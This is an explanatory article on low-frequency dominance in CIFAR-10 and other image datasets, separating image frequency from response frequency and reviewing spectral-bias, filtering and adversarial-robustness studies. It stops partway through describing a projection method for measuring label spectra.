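# Low-frequency dominance in CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, and the argument that small changes to an image rarely change its label

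## Two meanings of frequency, and the argument about labels

A neural network that classifies images is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. During training, gradient descent changes those weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of labelled examples. Large networks usually have enough weights to memorise every label in the training set, even random ones. Yet after training on real photographs, they also classify most new photographs correctly. Researchers call this generalisation, and they still disagree about why it happens.

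One explanation for why neural networks do well on images uses Fourier analysis, which writes a signal as a sum of waves. A signal is low-frequency dominant if the slow waves carry most of its strength. The explanation is that image classification is a low-frequency problem and networks tend to find low-frequency solutions. People often support this by observing that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Whether the explanation is coherent depends on what "frequency" means, and the literature uses the word for two different things.

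### CIFAR-10 and pixel space

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of the images and are tested on the other 10,000. The classes don't overlap, partly because their definitions exclude awkward cases such as pickup trucks. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, while "truck" includes only big trucks.

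Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. With these numbers as coordinates, every possible 32 × 32 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. Nearly all of these images look like television static. The label function maps a point to its class, and CIFAR-10 gives the function's value at only 60,000 points.

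There are two common ways to measure how far apart two images are. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their 3,072 values, and the maximum-pixel distance is the largest single difference. Studies of robustness usually cap the maximum-pixel distance at 8/255, or about 0.0314, which is hard to see. The largest Euclidean distance this cap allows is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which occurs when every value changes by the full 0.0314.

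Euclidean distance and maximum-pixel distance can rank the same changes very differently. Turning one black pixel white moves an image by √3, or 1.73, in Euclidean distance, about as far as changing all 3,072 values by 8/255. But the maximum-pixel distance of the one-pixel change is 1, about 32 times the cap of 8/255.

### Frequency across an image

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines each meaning of frequency separately. Image frequency describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. A uniformly grey image has only the zero frequency, and a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. The usual unit is cycles per image. On a grid 32 pixels wide, the fastest possible pattern has columns that are alternately light and dark, which gives 16 cycles per image.

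The Fourier transform finds how much of each wave an image contains. For a single-channel image $I$ with $N$ by $N$ pixels, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, use the standard form:

$$\hat{I}(k,l)=\sum_{a,b} I(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ka+lb)/N}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ give a pixel's position and each run from 0 to $N-1$, so the sum covers every pixel. The exponential is a wave with $k$ cycles in one direction and $l$ in the other. The formula multiplies each pixel by the wave's value at that position and adds up the products. If the image rises and falls in step with the wave, the sum is large; otherwise the products mostly cancel. The size of the sum is the amplitude at that frequency, and its square is the power. An inverse transform rebuilds the image from the amplitudes and phases, so an experimenter can delete the frequencies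 above or below a cutoff and look at what remains. Deleting the high frequencies (low-pass filtering) blurs the picture, while deleting the low ones (high-pass filtering) leaves little more than edges and texture.

### Frequency across pixel space

Response frequency describes how fast a function's output changes as its input changes. In classification, the input is an entire image. Xu and colleagues illustrate response frequency with the zeros and ones from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. The label function takes 784 numbers and returns 0 or 1, and each of its frequencies has 784 components, one for each pixel. The component for a pixel measures how quickly the output varies as that pixel alone gets brighter or darker. For CIFAR-10, a frequency has 3,072 components.

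With $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a label $y_j$ for each (say 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else), the transform becomes

$$\hat{y}(\mathbf{k})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,\mathbf{k}\cdot x_j}$$

This resembles the image formula, but the sum runs over images instead of pixels, and labels replace brightness. Each wave now varies across pixel space, so its frequency is measured in cycles per unit of Euclidean distance. Nobody can compute the transform at every frequency. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022) point out in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* that even two frequency values per dimension would require 2^784 evaluations for MNIST. The same count for CIFAR-10 has 925 digits. Researchers therefore measure label frequencies along a few chosen directions or compare coarse averages.

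Two invented rules show that a rule can depend only on a high image frequency and still have a low response frequency, or the reverse. The first measures how strongly an image contains the finest stripes by adding up the even columns and subtracting the odd ones. It depends only on the highest image frequency, but its output is a weighted sum of pixel values, which changes steadily as the image changes, so its response frequency is very low. The second takes the average brightness of the image and returns "yes" if the third decimal place is even. Average brightness is the zero image frequency, but the answer flips each time the whole image brightens by 0.001, a Euclidean distance of 0.055, so the response frequency is very high.

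The two meanings coincide when a network learns to reproduce a single image. Xu (2018), in *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis*, trained a network to do this with a photograph. The input was a position in the picture and the output was the brightness there. The function that the network has to learn is the image itself, so its response frequencies are the image's own frequencies. The network produced a blurry version first and filled in the detail later. This example probably adds to the confusion, because readers may carry the result over to classification, where the input is a whole image and the function to be learned is not the image.

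### What low response frequency implies about stability

A wave of height 1 that completes $K$ cycles per unit of distance climbs from zero to its peak over a distance of $1/(4K)$, a quarter of a cycle, and hardly changes over much shorter distances. By Bernstein's inequality, any function that stays between −1 and 1 and contains no frequencies above $K$ has a slope of at most $2\pi K$, so it can change by at most 0.063 over a distance of $1/(100K)$.

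A perturbation of the usual size, 8/255, can move an image a distance of at most 1.74. A wave that rises from zero to its peak over that distance has a frequency of about 0.14 cycles per unit of distance. Much slower waves are nearly flat within that distance, and faster ones may rise all the way from zero to their peak.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves a version for functions with no sharp cutoff. The Lipschitz constant $K_f$ of a function is the steepest slope it has anywhere, and for a differentiable function whose amplitudes have a finite total,

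$$K_f \le \int 2\pi\,\lVert\zeta\rVert\,\lvert\hat f(\zeta)\rvert\,d\zeta$$

The function $f$ can be written as a sum of waves, and a wave of frequency $\zeta$ and amplitude $\lvert\hat f(\zeta)\rvert$ is never steeper than $2\pi\lVert\zeta\rVert\lvert\hat f(\zeta)\rvert$. If every wave were steepest at the same place and in the same direction, the slopes would add up to the integral, so the slope of $f$ cannot be larger than that. The bound is loose because the waves seldom line up this way. For a bell-shaped bump in two dimensions, which Luo checks, it is about twice the true maximum slope. Because of the factor $\lVert\zeta\rVert$, a small amplitude at a high frequency can matter as much for stability as a large amplitude at a low one.

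A function with most of its power at low frequencies is stable on average, but that doesn't guarantee stability at any particular image. For example, a function might take the values +1 and −1 and vary slowly, except that its sign is flipped inside small pockets, scattered at random, that fill 1 per cent of the space. The disturbance has only 4 per cent of the function's power, so low frequencies still dominate. But a tiny push can now change the sign at any point next to a pocket.

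### Why stability does not imply low frequency

Conversely, a label function need not be low-frequency just because small changes rarely alter the label. This inference is the usual popular argument, but it is invalid for two reasons.

Stability near the data doesn't constrain the label function in the rest of pixel space. Suppose all the cats are in one cluster and all the ships in another, and the label is constant within a distance of 2 of every image. Between the clusters, the function could be smooth or oscillate a thousand times, and tests that make small changes to real images would not detect the difference. It is also unclear what value the true label function should have there. Most of pixel space is static that shows neither a cat nor a ship, and CIFAR-10 has no label even for some recognizable objects, such as pickup trucks.

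Neural networks show the same difference between behaviour at the data and behaviour elsewhere. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, fitted networks to 600 points sampled from a staircase-shaped function of one variable. The network fitted the points whether its random initial weights were small (standard deviation 0.1) or large (standard deviation 10), but between the points it behaved sensibly with the small weights and fluctuated wildly with the large ones. On real images, Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes to training which improve test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tend to produce functions with *higher* response frequencies overall but lower ones near each class's examples. If that is right, whether a good classifier is low-frequency depends on where in pixel space one looks.

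The other reason is that labels jump from "cat" to "not cat" with nothing in between. A jump contains power at arbitrarily high frequencies, because no finite collection of smooth waves can add up to a vertical step. For example, a square wave alternates between +1 and −1 in equal stretches. Its slowest component holds 81 per cent of the power, the component three times as fast holds 9 per cent, and the one five times as fast holds 3 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is spread over infinitely many higher frequencies. Yet moving a point in the middle of a flat stretch doesn't change its value unless the move carries it to the edge. In 2018 experiments, Xu and colleagues rounded a smooth sum of three sine waves to the nearest step. The three main frequency peaks remained, and small extra peaks appeared at other frequencies.

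A jump also means that Bernstein's inequality cannot apply directly to hard labels, because they violate its assumption that there are no frequencies above $K$. It can apply to a smoothed version of the labels, or approximately to a network's output probabilities before they are rounded to a decision.

### The four claims

The argument about images and networks contains four separate claims:

1. Images have most of their power at low image frequencies.
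2. The label function has most of its power at low response frequencies.
3. Small perturbations of an image rarely change its label.
4. Networks trained by gradient descent prefer functions with low response frequencies, and therefore generalise on images.

In 2018, Xu and colleagues observed that networks tend to fit the low-frequency components of a target before the high-frequency ones, and named this the frequency principle. At almost the same time, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) reported much the same thing in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, describing it as a bias towards functions that "vary globally without local fluctuations". "Spectral bias" and "frequency principle" now refer to the same phenomenon.

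This preference can help a network generalise because a finite training set cannot be used to distinguish certain slow waves from certain fast ones. If the samples sit at the whole numbers, for example, a wave with 0.1 cycles per unit and a wave with 1.1 cycles per unit pass through the same points. A network that keeps its high frequencies small will fit the slow wave. If the true function is also slow, the network is right between the samples too. The argument therefore depends on the *target* being low-frequency, and in classification the target is the label function.

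The 2018 paper supports its argument by appealing to "low-frequency dominant natural signals (e.g., image and sound)", whose power decays at high frequencies. That is true of brightness across a photograph and of air pressure over time, but a classifier doesn't have to reproduce either. The mistake is only in the justification, because the paper's measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 did use the labels. The 2019 paper states that it means response frequency and "NOT image (or input) frequency". It bases its argument about generalisation on the low-frequency dominance of the labels, and contrasts them with the parity function, whose power is at high frequencies.

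The mistake has persisted since it was corrected. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) offers the frequency principle as a partial explanation of why networks generalise on natural data, on the grounds that such data "typically has most of its energy in low frequencies". To a reader thinking of images, this is a claim about brightness, but the explanation needs a claim about labels. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain of "wide misconceptions" on this point in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*.

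Two thought experiments show that neither claim implies the other. The first shuffles the CIFAR-10 labels at random and leaves the images unchanged. Low frequencies still dominate the images' spectra, but the labels no longer depend on position in pixel space, so their power spreads over all response frequencies. The second keeps the original labels and scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. The images then look almost like static, full of high image frequencies. But the scrambling only reorders the coordinates of pixel space, so every distance between images stays the same, and the label function has the same power at each response frequency as before.

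The two kinds of frequency may still be connected in practice, and there is evidence that they are. Fridovich-Keil finds that the spectral bias of image classifiers is sensitive to the low frequencies prevalent in natural images. Luo trained a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, on three versions of CIFAR-10: the original, a low-pass version and a high-pass version. When the network was trained only on high image frequencies, its output was more sensitive to small changes in the input. These findings are about what particular networks learn from particular images, and the two kinds of frequency remain distinct.

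Researchers also disagree about whether networks prefer low *image* frequencies. Li and colleagues state that the low-to-high order holds for both image and response frequency. He and colleagues accept it only for response frequency. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they argue that the network first learns whichever image frequencies stand out in the average image of each class, and that these need not be low. They are low in most real datasets, which would explain why the two accounts are hard to tell apart on ordinary photographs.

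## Removing coarse or fine detail from images

The claim that images have most of their power at low frequencies is the easiest of the four to check and the least disputed. To test whether it matters for labels, experimenters remove the coarse or the fine detail from a set of images and see whether a network can still tell the classes apart.

### The power law

In photographs of natural scenes, power falls with image frequency in a regular way. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, credit the law to work from 1987 by Field and by Burton and Moorhead, and state it as

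$$P(w)\propto\frac{A}{|w|^{2-\eta}}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the power of the wave with frequency $w$. The constants $A$ and $\eta$ vary with the type of image, but $\eta$ is usually small, so power falls roughly as one over frequency squared. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) also uses an exponent of about 2. With an exponent of 2, a wave with 16 cycles per image has 1/256 of the power and 1/16 of the amplitude of a wave with one cycle.

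In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of all the CIFAR-10 validation images and found more amplitude at low frequencies. They published the spectrum as a picture and did not fit a power-law exponent. The exponent may not be exactly 2 for images this small, so calculations that assume 2 are approximate.

The low frequencies dominate less than the factor of 256 suggests, because an image contains few slow waves and many fast ones. The number of waves with a frequency near $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, like the circumference of a circle. If each has power $C/r^2$, the total power between a frequency $f$ and its double is

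$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{C}{r^{2}}\,2\pi r\,dr = 2\pi C\ln 2$$

This doesn't depend on $f$, so every octave (every doubling of frequency) holds the same power. The range from 1 to 16 cycles covers four octaves, so the coarse waves from 1 to 4 cycles, which cover two, hold half the power. On a 32 by 32 grid they make up only 48 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, or about 5 per cent. Summing the law over individual coefficients instead of integrating gives them a slightly larger share of the power, about 56 per cent. The octave from 8 to 16 cycles holds nearly a quarter of the power, but spreads it over about 600 coefficients, so each one is weak.

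### How a filter divides an image

An experimenter filters a CIFAR-10 image in four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel, which gives 1,024 coefficients per channel.
2. Arrange the coefficients on a grid with the zero frequency at the centre, so that frequency increases outwards.
3. For a low-pass image, keep the coefficients within a distance $r$ of the centre and set the others to zero. For a high-pass image, do the reverse.
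4. Apply the inverse transform to get pixels back.

The transform is linear, so the low-pass and high-pass images add up to the original. A high-pass image is very faint, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale theirs to make the patterns visible.

Published cutoffs need care to compare because the filters have different shapes. Jo and Bengio keep the frequencies inside a circle of radius $r$. Yin and colleagues keep a square and call its full side the "bandwidth", so a bandwidth of 15 keeps waves of up to 7 cycles in each direction. The circle of radius 11 that Jo and Bengio used for CIFAR-10 contains 377 of the 1,024 coefficients and, under the power law, about 85 per cent of the power, excluding average brightness.

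### Coarse detail in CIFAR-10

The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on whether the experimenters filtered the training images, the test images or both. Filtering both measures how much label information the filter leaves in place. Filtering only the test images measures how much a network trained on ordinary images depends on what the filter removed. Filtering only the training images measures whether a rule learned from part of the spectrum still works on unfiltered images.

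Jo and Bengio used a 200-layer ResNet, a common design of convolutional network, for all of this. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on filtered images and tested it on ordinary ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) tests an ordinary network more harshly, with a cutoff of 5. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10 per cent.

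| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 96.3% | Yin and colleagues |
| Low-pass, up to 7 cycles each way | The same | 92.4% | Yin and colleagues |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 94.8% | Jo and Bengio |
| Low-pass, radius 11 | The same | 92.9% | Jo and Bengio |
| Low-pass, radius 11 | Ordinary | 93.7% | Jo and Bengio |
| Ordinary | Low-pass, radius 11 | 76.6% | Jo and Bengio |
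| Ordinary | Low-pass, radius 5 | 18.6% | *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* |
| Low-pass, radius 4 | Ordinary | 61.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Low-pass, radius 12 | Ordinary | 75.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| High-pass, radius 4 | Ordinary | 20.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| High-pass, radius 12 | Ordinary | 10.0% | Wang and colleagues |

When Yin and colleagues applied a low-pass filter during both training and testing, keeping 225 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel, their network's accuracy fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Most of the information a network needs to classify CIFAR-10 images is therefore available below 8 cycles per image.

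A network trained only on ordinary images does much worse on blurred ones. Jo and Bengio's network lost 18 points at a cutoff where they judged the objects still easy to recognise, though they judged this by eye and didn't test other people. At a cutoff of 5, an ordinary network scored 18.6 per cent. A second network in the same experiment, trained with a penalty that pushed it towards low image frequencies, scored 78.3 per cent on the same images, so they still contain label information.

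Jo and Bengio concluded that convolutional networks learn surface statistics of the images instead of abstract concepts. They also deleted a random tenth of the Fourier coefficients, the same ones in every image. A network trained on these randomly filtered images scored 94.1 per cent on test images filtered the same way but only 65.8 per cent on low-pass images. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers barely changed gaps like this one. Training on ordinary, low-pass and randomly filtered images together raised accuracy to at least 92.7 per cent on all three, though Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network any concepts.

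Their results also fit the explanation Yin and colleagues favour, that training doesn't prepare a network for images unlike those in its training set. Either way, the networks' failure doesn't show that the labels depend on fine detail, because networks trained on low-pass images classified them well.

Wang and colleagues give eight examples from the CIFAR-10 test set in which the network classifies the original and the high-pass image correctly but the low-pass image wrongly. To a person, the low-pass image looks almost identical to the original. They selected these eight, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

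They derive a simple result about robustness from such cases. If people give the original and the low-pass image the same label but the network gives them different labels, the network must be wrong about one of the two. It therefore cannot be both accurate on the original and robust to every change as large as the blur.

Pixel values within a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the squared deviations of all 3,072 values add up to roughly 123. Under the inverse-square power law, about 12 per cent of this total lies at frequencies beyond a radius of 12, and removing it by blurring moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. If power fell as the inverse cube of frequency, the distance would be about 1.6. A perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the largest usually allowed, moves the image at most 1.74, so blurring changes the image by about the same amount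 or perhaps twice as much. Near sharp edges, blurring also changes individual pixels by much more than 8/255. Stability under blur is therefore only weak evidence of stability under tiny pixel changes, and vice versa.

People also seem to rely on coarse detail, at least when they see a picture briefly. Wolff and colleagues compared networks with people who had seen each image for 200 milliseconds. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if a network and a person make mistakes on the same images no more often than chance, and 1 if they agree perfectly. For a large model trained on captioned photographs, blurring the test images raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37. The blur that raised it most roughly matched the range of frequencies human vision is sensitive to at short viewing times. Since people supply the labels, this gives some reason to expect labels to follow coarse detail.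 However, the study used photographs of everyday objects, and the effect peaked at a moderate blur and reversed with stronger blur.

### Fine detail that people can hardly see

High-pass images contain label information too. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered versions of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The networks classified more than 50 per cent of images correctly using only high frequencies, even though the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. Using only very low frequencies, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour, they scored above 30 per cent. Guessing would score 0.1 per cent, and the standard network scored 76 per cent on unfiltered images.

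These two figures don't show whether coarse or fine detail matters more, because the result depends on where the experimenter puts the two cutoffs. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy drops much faster as they remove low frequencies than as they remove high ones.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment includes a high-pass network that scored 93.8 per cent, but its filter left most of the coarse detail in place, so the score is not strong evidence for the importance of fine detail. The filter had a bandwidth of 31 on a grid of 32 and deleted only the 63 coefficients with a frequency of zero in at least one direction, which represent the average brightness and the purely horizontal and vertical stripes.

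Wang and colleagues trained networks on high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and the networks scored between 9 and 20 per cent on the ordinary test set. This is compatible with the ImageNet result, though it looks like the opposite, because Wang and colleagues changed the images between training and testing. The networks learned from faint edges and were then tested on images in which coarse patterns are many times stronger. The low scores show that the rule the networks learned doesn't transfer to ordinary images, but they are weak evidence of how much label information the edges contain.

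Wang and colleagues' networks reached only 77.1 per cent accuracy after training on images low-pass filtered at a radius of 16, which removes almost nothing except the corners of the spectrum. Jo and Bengio's reached 93.7 per cent with a stricter cutoff of 11. Most of that difference probably comes from the training procedure, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, used STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes. They separated low from high frequencies at 0.3 of the highest frequency, and replaced the unwanted frequencies with the same frequencies from randomly chosen training images rather than deleting them. An 18-layer ResNet reached high training accuracy on both the low-frequency and high-frequency versions. But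 the network trained on high frequencies failed to generalise well to the validation images, while the one trained on low frequencies generalised better and was more robust to random noise.

The replacement makes the comparison unequal. In the high-frequency dataset, each picture has the coarse structure of another picture, often from a different class, and under the power law that structure accounts for about 70 per cent of the power. The network has to find a faint signal under a strong misleading one, whereas in the low-frequency dataset the misleading signal is the weaker one. High training accuracy isn't informative, because a network of this size can memorise its training set. The experiment does show which signal is easier to use, which is probably more relevant to ordinary training.

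Wang and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary images with either true or shuffled labels, and repeatedly tested it on low-pass copies of the training set. With the true labels, the network classified about 40 per cent of the copies correctly after one pass through the data, even at a radius of 4. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that carried over to these copies, and it needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. The images were the same in both cases, so the power spectrum alone cannot explain the early success on coarse detail. They think the network picks up coarse detail first because its relation to the labels holds across many images. The large variance of coarse patterns probably also speeds up learning.

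### Datasets whose labels depend on texture

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain everyday objects with recognisable shapes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared CIFAR-10 with datasets in which object shape matters little. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and grouped its coefficients into diagonals of increasing frequency. They trained a new 50-layer ResNet for each number of deleted diagonals. In a separate test, they deleted one diagonal at a time from only the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

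On CIFAR-10 the network used a broad range of frequencies, and the lowest 22 of the 63 diagonals contributed about equally to accuracy. Deleting the lowest six before training raised accuracy by 0.6 points, a little more than the variation between runs. These six contain the average brightness and waves of up to about 2.5 cycles per image. Under the power law, those waves hold roughly a third of the power that is not in the average brightness. Deleting more than six diagonals lowered accuracy sharply. Power is therefore a poor guide to usefulness even within CIFAR-10, because the network can do without the strongest waves but needs the moderately slow ones. Şirin and colleagues report that Abello, Hirata and Wang had already found in 2021 that some frequencies in the lower half of the spectrum matter more to CIFAR-10 networks than the lowest ones do.

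The texture datasets included microscope slides of tissue, fabrics, and photographs of ground surfaces such as grass and leaves. Ordinary networks depended heavily on the lowest few diagonals, but deleting those diagonals before training raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent. For the ground surfaces, deleting only the lowest coefficient of each colour channel, which is the channel's average brightness, raised the mean accuracy over six training configurations from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent. Şirin and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but predict the class poorly. Accuracy improved in ten of twelve combinations of network and dataset. The two exceptions were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on the fabrics.

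High frequencies hold little of the power in these images too, but finer detail is better evidence for the label, so a network that relies on the frequencies with the most power learns a worse classifier. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument that image labels depend on low frequencies because images are mostly low-frequency.

### Weight decay and the first layer

Weight decay pulls all of a network's weights towards zero during training and often improves generalisation. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, proposes that it works as a low-pass filter. Lu trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured the spectrum of the 3 by 3 filters in its first layer, which act directly on the pixels. The high-frequency energy of these filters grew to 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay, and to 2.4 times with it. Test accuracy was 92.0 per cent without it and 94.5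 per cent with it.

A serious weakness of the measure is that it compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, not with the total energy of the filters. Weight decay shrinks weights at every frequency, so the same numbers would appear if it had reduced all frequencies in equal proportion. A control in the same experiment, dropout, also counts against the proposed explanation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. It held the growth to 2.6 times, almost as low as weight decay did, but its test accuracy was 91.7 per cent, slightly below the network without either technique. If suppressing high frequencies in the first layer produced the gain in accuracy, dropout should have produced one as well.

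Lu's paper also uses "frequency" in two senses. Before the CIFAR-10 experiment, Lu trained a small network to reproduce the sum of three sine waves in one variable. Moderate weight decay worsened the network's fit to the slowest wave by 3 per cent, the middle one by 43 per cent and the fastest by 34 per cent. The sine waves have response frequencies, whereas the first-layer filters of an image network respond to image frequencies. A network could have very smooth first-layer filters and still change its output abruptly in later layers, so the sine-wave result doesn't support the claim about images.

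### The image frequency of adversarial perturbations

The argument that small changes rarely alter an image's label is about the labels people give. An attacker can usually find a change within 8/255 that makes an ordinary network misclassify an image. A common view is that these adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, and that networks therefore go wrong on fine detail. If so, removing the fine detail should protect them.

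Yin and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network and on one that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples to resist them. They attacked every test image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. The perturbations had about equal strength at all frequencies for the ordinary network, but for the adversarially trained one they were stronger at low frequencies, much as natural images are.

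Part of the dispute is about whether to judge a perturbation's frequency relative to the image or in absolute terms. A perturbation with equal power at every frequency is high-frequency relative to a photograph, whose power falls steeply with frequency, but not in absolute terms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan measured the ratio of image power to perturbation power at each frequency, for several attacks and several kinds of noise. The ratio fell with frequency in much the same way as the image's own power. White noise, for example, has the same power at every frequency, so it can swamp a faint wave with 16 cycles across the image while barely disturbing a strong one-cycle wave.

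Yin and colleagues also added single waves, each with a Euclidean norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed because attackers could still use the middle frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise made networks more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. On images with artificial fog, which alters mostly coarse detail, accuracy was 90.0 per cent for the ordinary network, 72.6 per cent with adversarial training and 71.9 per cent with noise training.

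Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies make an adversarial perturbation harmful. They applied low-pass filters with gradually higher cutoffs to adversarial CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy at each cutoff. For convolutional networks, accuracy on adversarial and natural images was almost identical when only low frequencies remained. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the adversarial images peaked at about 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so the harmful part of the perturbation was in the middle and high frequencies.

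With vision transformers, by contrast, even at low cutoffs accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on the adversarial images than on the natural ones, so the low and middle frequencies of the perturbation caused much of the drop in accuracy. The pattern was the same on two other datasets and with three other attack methods.

Chen and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that filtering out the harmful frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Accuracy on the filtered images never rose much above 40 per cent, even though the attacker had not prepared for the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for perturbations that pass through it, as one would expect from the results of Yin and colleagues.

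In these experiments, the harmful frequencies depend on the architecture, training method and attack, even though the images are the same throughout. The results therefore don't support a general rule that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. They show how sensitive particular networks are, but give very little evidence about how the true labels vary. Whether a change preserves the true label depends on whether people still see the original class.

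### From power to labels

The power spectrum of a set of images does not determine which detail the labels depend on. Dividing every Fourier coefficient by its typical size across the dataset gives new images with equal power at all frequencies. This operation is reversible, so each new image can keep the label of the original. The new images contain the same information about the labels, but low frequencies no longer dominate.

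This rescaling does change the distances between images, however, and here the power law matters for labels. The squared Euclidean distance between two images is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared differences between their Fourier coefficients. Images differ far more in their coarse coefficients than in their fine ones, and under the power law a one-cycle coefficient typically varies 16 times as much from image to image as a 16-cycle coefficient.

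Suppose that a label depends on a single coefficient and changes from "cat" to "ship" over that coefficient's typical range. If it is the one-cycle coefficient, the change happens over a distance 16 times as long as it would for the 16-cycle coefficient, so the response frequency is about 16 times lower. The power law therefore implies a low response frequency for labels that depend on coarse detail in a simple way, but not for labels that depend on fine texture.

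Luo's comparison of low-pass and high-pass training fits this reasoning, though it concerns networks and not true labels. Luo also repeated the training with ten low-pass cutoffs, from 0.1 to 1.0 times the highest frequency, and each time measured the network's steepest slope over 500 validation images. The slope tended to be steeper when the training images contained more high-frequency detail.

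For CIFAR-10, the first half of the condition largely holds, since a network can reach 92.4 per cent accuracy from waves of up to 7 cycles. No filtering experiment can establish the second half, that the dependence is simple. The invented rule about the third decimal place of the average brightness would survive any amount of blurring, yet its response frequency is very high.

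## Fourier measurements of the CIFAR-10 labels

Claim 2 is that the label function has most of its power at low response frequencies. Filtering the images cannot show how the labels vary across pixel space, so the direct way to check this claim is to take a Fourier transform of the labels. Xu and colleagues tried this in their 2018 and 2019 papers on the frequency principle. One of their methods examines a single direction in pixel space, and the other averages labels over neighbouring images. In a later overview, they count this work as verification of the principle on high-dimensional real datasets.

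### Why nobody can compute the full transform

The measurement is simple for a function of one variable. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* describes the usual set-up, in which the experimenter trains a network with one input and one output and takes the Fourier transform of the output minus the target at successive stages of training.

A laptop can still compute a single Fourier coefficient for CIFAR-10 in a fraction of a second, since it takes one multiplication per pixel value per image, or about 154 million for the 50,000 training images. Computing all the coefficients is infeasible because there are so many that their number has 925 digits.

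Sampling frequencies at random below some cutoff doesn't help, because almost all of the samples will lie just below the cutoff. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. The share of the volume within 99 per cent of the radius is $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4\times10^{-14}$.

The shortage of images is another obstacle, and a faster computer would not remove it. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that at most $N$ waves can be linearly independent on $N$ data points. Once $N$ independent waves are chosen, any other wave takes the same values on the data as some combination of them. The number of points would have to grow exponentially with the dimension for ordinary Fourier waves to give a useful notion of frequency. As with the samples at whole numbers, slow and fast waves can fit the same labels, so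 the data alone don't determine the "true" spectrum.

### The projection method

The projection method reduces each image to one number and then does ordinary one-dimensional Fourier analysis. The fullest recipe is in Xu (2018), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions*, where the example is MNIST:

1. Subtract the average image from every image.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. For photographs this is usually close to overall brightness.
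3. Project each image onto that direction, which gives one number per image, and rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. Call them $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
4. Choose one of the ten classes, and let $y_j$ be 1 if image $j$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise.
5. For each frequency $k$, compute

$$\hat{y}(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,e^{-2\pi i k x_j}$$

Plotting the size of $\hat y(k)$ against $k$ gives the spectrum of the labels along that direction.

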